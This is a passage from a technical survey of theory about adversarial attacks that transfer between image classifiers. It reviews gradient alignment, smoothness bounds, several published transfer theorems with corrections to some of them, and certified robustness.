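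The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Of the 15.18 directions that defeated the first network on average, only 2.24 transferred. Yet random perturbations from the space spanned by the directions defeated the second network 63% of the time, probably because the sum of several directions lies closer to the gradient than any one of them.

These experiments used a large budget, allowing perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of up to 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the lemma, 44 perpendicular directions cannot all have an alignment above 0.15. An attack that keeps only 15% of the direct gain can still succeed if the budget is large enough, so the count of 44 depends on the budget as well as on the network.

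### How far apart are the boundaries?

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image can move in a given direction before each of two models changes its answer. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the models' boundaries in that direction. They compared a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network in three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image with a different label, and towards a random input that the model puts in a different class.

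For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. For example, the logistic model's boundary was about 4 units from a typical digit in the direction of the nearest image with a different label, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from the logistic model's. The main exception was when the support vector machine was the surrogate. The gaps in its adversarial directions were much larger, which the researchers attribute to how their implementation handled more than two classes.

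These distances help explain why adversarial training did not stop transfer in their experiment. An average perturbation of 1.64 reached the boundary of an undefended neural network. The average gap between that boundary and another network's was 0.32 if the other network was undefended and 0.63 if it was adversarially trained. The defended network's boundary was therefore about 2.27 away on average, well within the budget of 5. A smaller budget, such as 2, would often have been enough for the undefended target but too small for the defended one. For some images, the gap is also much larger than the average.

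### Adding smoothness

The linear approximation can be inaccurate if the gradient changes between the original image and the altered one. A model is called $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The error of the linear approximation is then at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. In the running example, with a predicted gain of 0.3 and a margin of 0.4, the transferred attack is certain to fail if $\beta$ is below 0.8. If $\beta$ is 2, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55, so the attack could succeed or fail. The approximation becomes less reliable at larger budgets because the predicted gain grows with $\epsilon$ but the possible error grows with $\epsilon^2$.

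*TRS* (2021) argues that perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent transfer unless the models are also smooth. For example, two boundaries could be shaped like the teeth of a saw, with one sloping up at 45 degrees wherever the other slopes down. The slopes are perpendicular everywhere, but if the teeth are tiny, which smoothness rules out, the boundaries are almost in the same place. Any attack that goes well past one will then also go past the other.

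The paper tested this on ensembles, groups of networks that make a joint prediction. Under a direct attack on MNIST with a max-norm budget of 0.1, an ensemble trained only to have perpendicular gradients classified 0.0% of images correctly, while one also trained for smoothness classified 93.0% correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01, the figures were 0.0% and 50.5%. Smoothness clearly helped, but direct attacks on a whole ensemble are only indirect evidence about transfer between its members, because a smoother network is also harder to attack directly.

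*TRS* also derives a lower and an upper bound on the chance that a targeted attack transfers. Its definition requires both models to classify the original input correctly and to give the attacker's chosen label $y_t$ to the altered one. Write $\rho$ for the largest share of attacks that may fail on the surrogate, $e_S$ and $e_T$ for the models' error rates on clean inputs, and $R_{\min}$ for the lowest gradient alignment over all inputs and labels. The lower bound is

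$$P\ge(1-\rho)-(e_S+e_T)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\rho)+c_S(1-\rho)}{c_T+\epsilon}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\rho)}{c_T+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}} .$$

The constants $c_S$ and $c_T$ combine each model's losses before and after the attack, its gradient norms and the error term $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. For the surrogate, $c_S$ is the largest value over all inputs, and for the target, $c_T$ is the smallest.

As printed, this bound is vacuous even when the surrogate and the target are the same network. In that case, $R_{\min}=1$ and the last term disappears. Since $c_S$ is a maximum and $c_T$ a minimum of nearly the same quantity, $c_S$ is at least as large as $c_T$. If $c_T+\epsilon$ is positive, the first fraction is therefore at least $1-\rho$, and the right-hand side is at most $-(e_S+e_T)$. The printed formula may contain a mistake, but the paper's claim that better alignment raises the guaranteed rate depends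 on that formula.

The upper bound is more useful, though only for small budgets:

$$P\le\frac{\bar J_S+\bar J_T}{J_{\min}-\epsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+R_{\max})/2}\Big)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\bar J_S$ and $\bar J_T$ are the models' average losses on clean inputs, $J_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model has for the wrong label $y_t$ on a clean input, $B$ is an upper bound on the gradient norms, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest alignment. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, and no direction can be better aligned than this with both gradients at once.

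Suppose both average losses are 0.1, $J_{\min}=3$, $\epsilon=0.5$, $B=2$ and $\beta=0.8$. The upper limit on the transfer rate is then 18% if the gradients are perpendicular and 25% if they are identical. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from the small budget, which also makes a direct attack difficult. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive, so a single clean image that either model nearly mistakes for the label $y_t$ can make the bound inapplicable.

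*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2023) adapts the lower bound by replacing the smoothness limit $\beta$, which covers every possible input, with the curvature of the loss at inputs from the data. This makes smoothness easier to measure, but an attack moves the image away from the data, and the gradient may change faster along the way than it does at the original image.

| Bound | What it needs besides the budget |
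|---|---|
| *TRS*, lower | The attack's success rate on the surrogate; both models' error rates, losses and gradient norms; a limit on how fast their gradients change; the lowest alignment over all inputs |
| *TRS*, upper | Both models' average clean losses; the lowest clean loss for the chosen wrong label; limits on the gradients' size and rate of change; the highest alignment over all inputs |
| Zhang and colleagues, lower | The attack's success rate on the surrogate; both models' error rates, losses and gradient norms; their curvature at the data; the lowest alignment over the data |

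Zhang and colleagues used their version to explain why surrogates trained on weak adversarial examples produce attacks that transfer better than those from ordinary surrogates, while training on stronger adversarial examples removes the benefit. They found that as the adversarial examples got stronger, smoothness improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while alignment with the targets kept falling. They argue that the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment at first but not later. This qualifies the earlier advice of Demontis and colleagues, who recommended strongly regularised surrogates after comparing only two levels of regularisation for each kind of classifier.

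### Why transfer can be one-way

Alignment between two models is the same in both directions, but transfer rates depend on which one is the surrogate. In the 2014 digit experiments, attacks from an ordinary network on a defended one caused only about half as many errors as attacks in the other direction. If transfer depended only on how similar two models are, the error rates should have been equal.

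The formula allows for such differences because the gain also depends on the target's gradient. Suppose two models have an alignment of 0.3 and margins of 0.2, and the budget is 0.5. If model A's gradient has norm 2 and model B's has norm 1, an attack from B raises A's loss by 0.3 and succeeds, while an attack from A raises B's loss by 0.15 and fails. Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss around the training images, so the defended network in the 2014 experiments was probably like model B.

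Under the max norm, even the share of the gain that carries over depends on the direction of transfer, because the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. For example, if two models have gradients (3, 1) and (1, −2), the sign attack on the first model raises both inputs. This changes the second model's loss by $\epsilon(1-2)=-\epsilon$, which makes its answer safer. The attack on the second model raises the first input and lowers the other, which changes the first model's loss by $\epsilon(3-1)=2\epsilon$. This asymmetry is evidence against explaining transfer by similarity alone, but it is consistent with the linear formula.

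### Targeted attacks

Alignment for untargeted attacks does not determine how well targeted attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm limit of 8/255, using surrogates trained with different penalties on their gradients. Two of these surrogates had almost the same untargeted transfer rate, 94.1% and 94.2%, but their targeted rates were 75.2% and 54.6%.

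A defender of the linear account can reply that a targeted attack follows a different gradient, one that lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Two models may have similar gradients for making an image look less like a panda but different gradients for making it look more like a bus. The derivation works for either gradient, but each wrong label then needs its own measurement of alignment. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem by studying two-class tasks, where the only wrong answer is the other class. *TRS* covers every label by taking the lowest or highest alignment among them, which makes its bounds looser.

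### What the attacker cannot measure

An attacker needs the target's gradient to compute the alignment, but an attacker with that gradient could attack the target directly, without a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that alignment cannot be measured directly in a black-box setting, and instead offer general advice on choosing surrogates.

An attacker could instead measure alignment with a few substitute targets, but could not check whether the substitutes resembled the real target. Levy and colleagues' ranking method has the same limitation. A defender has the target's gradient and can compute its alignment with any surrogate they have, but not with one the attacker trained in private.

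### Larger steps and models without gradients

Demontis and colleagues found that transferred attacks did better than direct ones in some of their poisoning experiments, although the linear formula rules this out because $R$ cannot exceed 1. They suggest that the attacker's search can get stuck on a small peak in the target's loss, while a smoother surrogate guides it to a higher peak. The formula's limit applies to the best possible attack on a linear loss, and real searches do not always find the best attack.

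The formula is harder to apply to random forests because a decision tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is the predicted gain. Yet small perturbations built on other models readily defeated random forests on the digit task. One tree chose between 8 and 9 based on whether a single pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that value from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware task, where the attack changed only a few features. For random forests, transfer depended on how many thresholds the perturbation crossed.

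The results on adversarially trained surrogates also conflict with the simple formula, under which transfer depends only on alignment for a fixed target and budget. Weak adversarial training lowered alignment but still improved transfer. Which surrogate does better can also depend on the budget. Against a DenseNet-121 network on CIFAR-10, one surrogate trained to have small input gradients did worse than an ordinary surrogate at a max-norm limit of 4/255 (63.7% against 70.7%) and better at 8/255 (96.9% against 93.0%). This fits the idea that alignment at the original image matters most for small steps and smoothness matters more as the steps get larger. The bounds that include smoothness account for this in principle, but they become looser as the budget grows.

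### Does "the boundaries agree" explain anything?

Saying that an attack transferred because the two models' boundaries were close together in the direction of the perturbation can be circular. Let $d_T$ be the distance from the image to the target's boundary in that direction. If the line in that direction crosses the boundary only once, saying that the attack transferred is the same as saying that $d_T$ is less than the length of the perturbation. The gap between the boundaries in that direction therefore only describes the transfer, without explaining it.

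This objection applies less to the other measurements by Tramèr and colleagues. The boundaries were also close together in the directions of ordinary images from another class and of random inputs, neither of which an attack had selected. Those gaps could have been large even if the attacks transferred, so their small size supports the more general claim that the models divide up the input space in similar ways.

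Gradient alignment is also partly independent of the outcome, since it can be measured on unaltered images before anyone runs an attack. But when both losses are linear, alignment is by definition the ratio of the transferred gain to the direct gain. The correlation Demontis and colleagues found is therefore mainly evidence that the linear approximation works for their models and budgets. It doesn't explain why models trained separately, sometimes on different data and with different architectures, have similar gradients. To explain that, a theory would have to derive the alignment from something else, such as the training data or the way the models learn.

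## What can be proved for restricted models and data

No theorem can derive transfer from the accuracy of the models alone. Suppose an attacker has built 1,000 altered photographs that have zero probability under the data, and we make two edited copies of an accurate target model. One copy labels all 1,000 images correctly and the other labels them all incorrectly, but both answer exactly as the original does on every other input. All three models are equally accurate because the altered images have zero probability, yet 0% of the attacks transfer to the first copy and 100% transfer to the second.

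A neural network's scores vary continuously with its input, so changing its answer on an image also changes its answer in a small region around that image. This region can be made arbitrarily small, and so can any effect on accuracy.

Much larger changes to a classifier can also leave its accuracy unchanged. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) convert any classifier into a new one that finds the nearest image the data distribution could produce and returns the original classifier's label for that image. The two classifiers agree on all real data. A perturbation that fools the new one must be at least half as long as the shortest change that turns the input into another realistic image and fools the original. Chen and Liu (2023) give a simpler case in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*. If two classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart, a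 classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer class makes no errors on the data, and no perturbation shorter than $\lambda$ can fool it. The transfer rate of such perturbations to this classifier is therefore zero, whatever surrogate they come from.

A better objection is that training does not produce arbitrary functions. Training a network on photographs would not produce the edited copies, and nobody can build the nearest-class classifier without knowing where all the data lie. Networks trained in similar ways might treat altered images alike even though their accuracy does not require it. That may well be true, but then a guarantee has to use some fact about the training or the data that rules out the edited copies.

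### Shifting an image towards the other class

Tramèr and colleagues tested the hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples, attacks built on one will transfer to the other. If this were true, a defender could stop transferred attacks only by also stopping direct ones. They proved a version of the hypothesis for one kind of perturbation, then found data on which the hypothesis fails.

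The attacker can compute the perturbation without a surrogate, by averaging the training images in each of two classes and shifting each image along the difference between the averages, towards the other class. A linear classifier that separates the classes well usually has weights that point roughly along this difference, so a large enough shift makes it misclassify the image.

Other models compute features $\phi(x)$ from the image and apply a linear classifier to them, so whether the shift works depends on how it changes the features. In a quadratic model, the features are products of pairs of pixels. Suppose one pixel is 0.6 in every 7 and 0.2 in every 3. Its square is then 0.36 in the 7s and 0.04 in the 3s, so lowering the pixel in a 7 moves both the pixel and its square towards their values for a 3.

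The theorem makes this precise. Write $m_\phi$ for half the difference between the two classes' average features, and $\Delta$ for the cosine of the angle between $m_\phi$ and the classifier's weights. The shift changes the features by $\alpha$ times $m_\phi$, plus $\beta$ times a perpendicular vector of the same length. With labels $y=\pm1$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha]\;\ge\;1+\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta| .$$

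The 1 on the right means that the average image must move about half the distance between the two class averages. The other term adds enough to cancel any sideways movement that helps the classifier. If the condition holds and $\Delta$ is much larger than the model's error rate, then by the theorem, the shift fools the model "with non-zero probability". The conclusion is weak because the proof only compares averages. If the average shift is as long as the average distance to the decision boundary, at least some images must cross it, but possibly very few.

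The proof also wrongly assumes that the weights' cosine with the perpendicular direction is at most $1-\Delta$. By Pythagoras' theorem, it can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. For the quadratic model tested in the paper, $\Delta$ was 0.51, so the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}|\beta|$ should be 1.69, not 0.96. The theorem still holds with the larger factor, but the paper's finding that the quadratic model meets the condition would need rechecking.

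In practice, the shift had a far larger effect than the theorem guarantees. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, a shift of $L_2$ length 4 reduced the models' accuracy as follows.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
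| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

The digits were still easy to read, though some had a faint trace of the other digit behind them. The convolutional network misclassified 24% of them even though the theorem does not apply to it. On Android malware, the same kind of shift changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average and reduced a network's accuracy from over 94% to 72%.

### A data set on which attacks do not transfer

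To refute the general hypothesis, Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels at the centre of each digit. The two pixels have the same sign in the 7s and opposite signs in the 3s.

The pixels $p$ and $q$ are each 1 or −1. If the two permitted patterns are equally common within each class, both pixels average zero in the 3s and in the 7s, so a linear model can't use either pixel and has to rely on the shape of the digit. But the product $pq$ is always 1 for a 7 and −1 for a 3, so a quadratic model can classify every digit from this product alone.

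Each model is then vulnerable to a different change. An attack on the linear model changes the strokes of the digit but not the sign of $pq$, so the quadratic model still classifies the digit correctly. An attack on the quadratic model changes the sign of $pq$, which the linear model cannot detect. (The paper describes this attack as flipping the sign of the two centre pixels, but flipping both would leave the product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.) More than 60% of attacks transferred between the two kinds of model on the original digits. Neither attack transferred on the altered digits, although both models were still accurate and still vulnerable to small perturbations.

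An attacker who knows both models can combine the two perturbations and fool both models at once. The models therefore share adversarial examples, but nothing directs an attack on one model toward them, so proving that shared adversarial examples exist does not prove that attacks transfer.

The two pixels are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data have this property. The counterexample also depends on the linear model being unable to compute the product. If both models could compute it, both might learn to rely on it, and attacks that change its sign would then transfer.

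### Shared adversarial examples for any two accurate classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues proved that shared adversarial examples exist for classifiers of any kind if a smooth generator produces every image from a list of random numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving the list by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$.

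Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\tau$ of the images, and that neither gives any single label to more than about half of them. The chance that a random image $x$ has a perturbation $v$, no longer than the budget $\epsilon$, that changes both classifiers' answers is then at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\epsilon/L)^2/2}-2\tau .$$

The proof uses the fact that, for a bell curve in many dimensions, nearly all random lists lie within a distance of 2 or 3 of any region with a probability of at least one half. For an image that both classifiers label "panda", this region contains the lists whose images neither classifier labels "panda". Most panda images therefore have such an image nearby, and moving to it changes both classifiers' labels. The $2\tau$ allows for images on which the classifiers already disagree.

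With $\tau=0.05$, the bound guarantees a shared adversarial example for 73% of images when the budget is $2L$, but for only 14% when it is $L$. When the budget is $L/2$, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing.

The perturbations that the theory guarantees are also much larger than the ones researchers find. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that any single classifier must have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's norm for a quarter of the images. When they tested real networks, perturbations of about 0.02% of the norm were enough to fool ordinary networks on a quarter of the images, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore does not explain why perturbations this small would be shared across classifiers.

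The assumption about the generator may also be false for photographs. The bound is strongest when the generator is smooth and takes a very long list of random numbers as input. But the theorem covers every classifier, including a person sorting the same images, so if people really are robust to small changes, no such generator can produce natural images, as Fawzi and colleagues point out.

### Linear classifiers and two-layer networks

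Some proofs give a direction in which the attacker can move an image. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) considers all linear classifiers that label every training image correctly. Among these, the maximum-margin classifier has the boundary farthest from its nearest training image, and its weights $w^*$ give a direction that works against all the others.

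The proof takes one line. The maximum-margin weights are a weighted sum of training images, $w^*=\sum_i a_i y_i x_i$, with no $a_i$ negative and $\sum_i a_i y_i=0$. Let another classifier have weights $w$ and offset $b$, and let $\gamma>0$ be its smallest score in favour of the correct label on any training image. Then

$$w\cdot w^*=\sum_i a_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)\;\ge\;\gamma\sum_i a_i>0 .$$

The offset can go into the sum because the $a_i y_i$ add up to zero. Moving an image with label $y$ along $-y\,w^*$ therefore lowers every such classifier's score for the correct label, and moving it far enough changes the prediction.

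The perturbation length needed depends on the target classifier. A perturbation just longer than the largest possible margin is enough to defeat any of these classifiers on at least one training image. Charles and colleagues go on to claim that one fixed length works for every such classifier on every training image. This does not follow from a guarantee about at least one image, and a small example refutes it. Suppose the training data are two positive points, at (1, 0) and (2, 10), and a negative point at (−1, 0). The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical axis, with a margin of 1. A classifier with weights of about (0.01, 1) also labels all three points correctly, but its score at (2, 10) is about 10, and each unit of movement along $w^*$ changes that score by only 0.01. The attacker would have to move the point about 1,000 units, and even further if the boundary were flatter.

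Charles and colleagues also cover classifiers with different training sets. They assume that two people each draw $n$ images independently from the same source, that no image is longer than $R$ and no weight vector longer than $B$, and that each classifier is confidently right on all but a share $\rho$ of its own training images. With a probability of at least $1-4/n^2$, there is then a single direction that works against both classifiers on at least

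$$(1-2\rho)\,n-2BR\sqrt n-4\sqrt{n\ln n}$$

of the images in each training set. If $\rho=0.05$ and $BR=10$, this comes to about 5,800 out of 10,000 images. For 1,000 images it is negative, so the theorem is vacuous. The proof also builds the direction from images that both classifiers label correctly, which an attacker without access to the target cannot identify.

Charles and colleagues' result for neural networks covers two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are zero or positive. Such a network applies a linear function, replaces every negative result with zero and takes a weighted sum of what is left. With these weights, the network's score is a convex function, so the inputs it labels −1 form a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

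Let $a$ be a training image labeled −1 and $b$ a training image labeled +1. Moving from $a$ in the direction $b-a$ reaches $b$, which is outside the convex region. If an attacker could move in that direction forever from some point in the region without leaving it, the same would be true from $a$, so no such point exists. Moving far enough in the direction $b-a$ therefore changes the label of every input that any such network labels −1, and the same direction works on linear classifiers.

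The theorem is much weaker than it sounds because it sets no limit on how far the attacker can move an image. For the image $a$ itself, turning it into $b$ is sure to be a long enough move. But if $a$ is a 3 and $b$ is a 7, the attacker has replaced one digit with another, and the network's new answer is correct. Charles and colleagues name a limit on the perturbation as a natural next step.

By contrast, they construct a data set on which the maximum-margin direction fails against these networks. Their experiments followed the same pattern. They trained 50 linear classifiers and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random digits. Attacks built on the networks transferred to the linear classifiers much better than random noise did, but attacks built on the linear classifiers worked only slightly better than noise against the networks.

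### What gradient training adds

None of these proofs uses any fact about how a network learns, so one can still object that training does not produce arbitrary functions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) do use such a fact in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. They study two-layer ReLU networks of any width trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of ordinary training with infinitely small steps.

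The data form $k$ round clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster has one label and a centre at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, and the directions from the origin to the centres are nearly perpendicular. The clusters are therefore far apart, and some two-layer network labels the data correctly and changes its output only after a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

Gradient flow does not find that network. Earlier work had shown that once the average training loss falls below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, gradient flow heads towards networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for having the smallest parameters that still give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training set, every such network is accurate on new data, but a perturbation much shorter than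 $\sqrt d$ changes its predicted label. The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, not on the test example or the trained network.

This proof comes closer than the others to what an attacker wants. Anyone who knew the clusters could work out the perturbation without a surrogate, and it would defeat every network that met the conditions. The proof also supports the objection about training, because robust networks exist for these data but gradient flow does not converge to them.

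The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. For images of 150,528 numbers, like the panda, with exactly perpendicular cluster centres, the assumptions allow at most eight clusters if the typical distance from each centre is $0.1\sqrt d$, and not even two if it is $\sqrt d$. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks, and photographs of pandas and buses probably do not form round clusters in pixel space.

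### Two newer proofs

As in the 2016 attack, an attacker can train a surrogate on the target's answers. In *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), the attacker does this in rounds, each time building an adversarial example on the surrogate. The paper proves that the example must transfer in some round if the surrogate learns well enough, the difference between the two models does not change too abruptly near the original image, and every surrogate has an adversarial example within the permitted distance.

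The theorem does not limit the number of rounds, and the attacker has to query the target throughout. An attacker with that access could test each example directly on the target. The assumptions also cannot all hold for a robust target. If no perturbation within the permitted distance fools the target, no example can transfer, so eventually either the students stop having adversarial examples or they stop learning well enough.

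*DRIFT* (2025) offers a proof for the defender, who places different filters in front of a classifier. It claims that an attack built on one filter succeeds on another with a probability of at most

$$C\,\epsilon\,G\,\Gamma ,$$

where $G$ reflects the size of the gradients, $\Gamma$ measures how well the two filters' gradients agree, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the loss near the image. The paper gives only a sketch of the proof, which appears to obtain $\Gamma$ by squaring the gradient alignment. But the transferred gain is proportional to the alignment itself, so squaring an alignment of 0.1 would make the gain look ten times too small. The bound also gives no value for $C$. If $C\epsilon G\Gamma$ is above 1, the bound is vacuous.

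### Data on a curved surface

Chen and Liu tried to explain transfer with a model of both the data and the classifiers. They assume that real images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper hanging in a room. They then assume that every classifier is a product of two parts:

$$f(x)=f_b(x)\cdot g(x).$$

The semantic part, $f_b$, represents what the classifier has learned about the labels. It is 1 on the region that the classifier has learned as the positive class, −1 on the region that it has learned as the negative class, and in between elsewhere, depending on which region is nearer. The geometric part, $g$, represents what it has learned about the shape of the data. In the case that matters most for transfer,

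$$g(x)=\frac{r-D(x)}{r+D(x)},$$

where $D(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the surface and $r$ is a length below the perturbation budget. The geometric part is 1 on the surface, falls to zero at a distance $r$, and is negative beyond that. The classifier's answer therefore reverses whenever an input is more than $r$ away from the surface.

Suppose $r$ is 0.3, the budget is 0.5 and the two classes are 4 apart. An attacker moves a positive example straight off the surface by 0.4. The semantic part is still about 0.82, because the positive class is much nearer than the negative one. But the geometric part is $-0.1/0.7\approx-0.14$, so the score falls from 1 to about −0.12 and the answer is wrong.

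Chen and Liu's Theorem 4.8 concerns a perfectly accurate target and a surrogate with the same geometric part. If a real image lies in a region to which the surrogate has learned to assign a label, even the wrong one, then every adversarial example for the surrogate at that image transfers to the target. The classes are too far apart for the semantic part to change sign within the budget, so only the geometric part can have reversed the surrogate's output, and it also reverses the target's. Chen and Liu use this result to explain the finding that inaccurate surrogates can still produce attacks that transfer.

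The theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, because all the adversarial examples come from a component the two models share exactly. If the target in the example had $r=0.45$, its geometric part would still be positive at a distance of 0.4, and the attack would fail. Chen and Liu also prove that attacks do not transfer at many images if each classifier's geometric part follows the regions it has learned rather than the whole surface. But at those images the target resists every perturbation within the budget, so direct attacks would fail too.

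They defend the model by proving that, for any accurate classifier, the model can represent an adversarial example close to each of the classifier's own. But they construct a separate geometric part for each classifier, so the proof gives no reason to expect two classifiers to share one. In an experiment, they trained a two-layer network on points in a plane and found that its score fell as the input moved away from the plane, which is weaker than the reversal their theorems rely on.

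**Curvature.** By Theorem 4.13, the target has an adversarial example at every real image if $r$ is smaller than both the budget and the radius of a tube around the surface in which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. Every smooth, closed surface of finite size has such a tube. The attacker can then reverse the answer by moving straight out from any image by slightly more than $r$. If the surface bends sharply or folds back on itself, moving away from one part can bring the attacker closer to another. Between two sheets that are 0.4 apart, no point is more than 0.2 from the surface, so with $r=0.3$ the attacker cannot reverse the answer there.

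Chen and Liu use this theorem to explain why transfer attacks succeed less often than other attacks. But the theorem concerns whether the target has adversarial examples at all, and if it has none, direct attacks fail too. Direct attacks on ordinary image networks almost always succeed, so curvature cannot be the main reason transfer attacks on them do worse.

### What neural networks lose

Real classifiers are neural networks, not products of these two functions. A ReLU network can imitate such a product to any accuracy, and Chen and Liu ask how much of the transfer theorem survives. Write $\tilde f_T$ for a network whose score differs from the ideal target's by at most $\kappa$ at every input, and assume the same for the surrogate. For any adversarial example $x'$ that defeats the surrogate network, their Theorem 5.7 proves only that

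$$\tilde f_T(x)\,\tilde f_T(x')\;\le\;2\kappa(1+\kappa)^2+2\kappa^2 .$$

The attack transfers if the target's scores on the original and altered images have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. With $\kappa=0.1$, the right-hand side is about 0.26. The target's score on the original image is at least 0.9 in favour of the correct label, so its score on the altered image may be as high as 0.29, which would leave the answer correct. A more accurate approximation does not restore the guarantee, because the right-hand side is positive for every $\kappa$ above zero. Chen and Liu acknowledge that the theorem guarantees a loss of confidence but not a wrong answer.

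The trouble comes from attacks that only just defeat the surrogate. If the surrogate's score on $x'$ is −0.01, an error of 0.1 in either network can change the sign. A short calculation shows that attacks which go further past the boundary do transfer. Suppose the attack brings the surrogate network's score down to $-m$, with $m>\kappa$. The ideal surrogate's score is then at most $-(m-\kappa)$, and since its semantic part is at most 1, the geometric part is at most $-(m-\kappa)$ too. The theorem limits the budget to $\lambda/2$, which keeps the target's semantic part at 0.5 or more. The target network's score is therefore at most

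$$-\tfrac12(m-\kappa)+\kappa ,$$

which is negative if $m>3\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.1$, an attack that brings the surrogate's score below −0.3 must transfer. (For an image that a model labels negative, reverse the signs of its scores.) This agrees with the digit experiments of 2013, in which enlarging the perturbations made them transfer far more often. The attacker can read the surrogate's score, but cannot check that the target has the same geometric part or that its $\kappa$ is small.

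### What each theorem asks the attacker to know

| Theorem | Kind of guarantee | What the attacker must know about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, shift between class averages | Conditional; covers some inputs, with no rate | How its features respond to the shift |
| Fawzi and colleagues, smooth generator | Existence, with a lower limit on the share of inputs | How often it disagrees with the surrogate; finding the perturbation may require the target itself |
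| Charles and colleagues, linear, same training set | Conditional; no limit on the size of the perturbation | That it is linear and labels every image in a known training set correctly |
| Charles and colleagues, linear, separate training sets | Existence, with high probability over the training sets | Which training images it labels correctly |
| Charles and colleagues, two-layer networks | Conditional; no limit on the size of the perturbation | That its output weights are not negative, and one image of each class that it labels correctly |
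| Frei and colleagues, gradient flow | Conditional, with high probability over the training set | That it is a two-layer network trained to a low loss on suitable clusters |
| Chen and Liu, Theorem 4.8 | Conditional; covers every attack at certain inputs | That it is accurate and has the same geometric part as the surrogate |
| *Model Mimic Attack* | Existence, after an unknown number of rounds | Its answers to queries in every round |

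An attacker might know some of these facts about a small linear spam filter trained on public data, but could check almost none of them for a company's private deep network.

### When a defender can be certain

If a defender proves that the target answers correctly everywhere within $\epsilon$ of an image, no transferred attack within that distance can succeed. This guarantee covers only that target and that image.

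The simplest certificate uses a limit on how fast the target's score can change. If the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and its margin in favour of the correct answer is $M$, no perturbation shorter than $M/K$ can change the answer. With a margin of 0.4 and $K=0.5$, the certified distance is 0.8, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 is certain to fail. But if the gradient at the image has a norm of 2, $K$ must be at least 2, and this method can certify a distance of at most 0.2.

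The limit $K$ only has to hold near the image, and such a local limit is often much smaller than one that holds everywhere. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) covers certificates of this kind, along with algorithms that verify a network's answers. It lists transferability among the important topics it does not discuss. Certification does not need a theory of transfer, because the proof involves only one model.

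Certificates for many images also limit the transfer rate. If a defender can certify 600 out of 1,000 test images, attacks can succeed on at most 400, so the target's error rate is at most 40% for any surrogate. The conditional rate could still be 100%. If a surrogate fails on only 300 images, all among the 400 without certificates, every attack that defeats it might also defeat the target.

Although a certificate can rule out attacks, the lack of one does not mean that an attack will succeed, because the method's bound may be too loose, like the vacuous one for AlexNet. Even if an adversarial example exists, an attacker working from a surrogate may never find it.

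The data may also limit how many images anyone can certify, however well a classifier is trained. If the smooth-generator assumption of Fawzi and colleagues holds for CIFAR-10, no classifier can be robust to changes of 10% of the image's norm on more than about 75% of the images. This limit constrains classifiers little at the smaller changes that most experiments use.

A certificate also covers only perturbations within the norm and budget used in its proof. Suppose a defender certifies the panda image against every perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of up to 0.5. The panda attack changed each of the 150,528 numbers by only 0.007, but its $L_2$ norm was about $0.007\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx2.7$, so this certificate would not cover it. A certificate against every perturbation with a max norm of up to 0.007 would cover the attack, but might not cover a slight rotation of the photograph.

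The defender must also certify the whole system that people use. If a company resizes each photograph before classifying it, a proof about the classifier alone does not guarantee how the system will classify the original file. Language models are harder to certify because a certificate must cover every input in a stated set, and nobody has agreed on a set that contains the jailbreaks an attacker might try.

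## Bounds that treat transfer as generalisation to unseen models

Learning theory has many guarantees about how well a model fitted to training examples will do on new ones. An attacker similarly fits an altered image to a few surrogate models, hoping it will also defeat a new one. Some researchers have therefore swapped the roles of models and data in learning theory's proofs to get guarantees about new targets.

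| Learning | Attacking |
|---|---|
| Training examples | Surrogate models |
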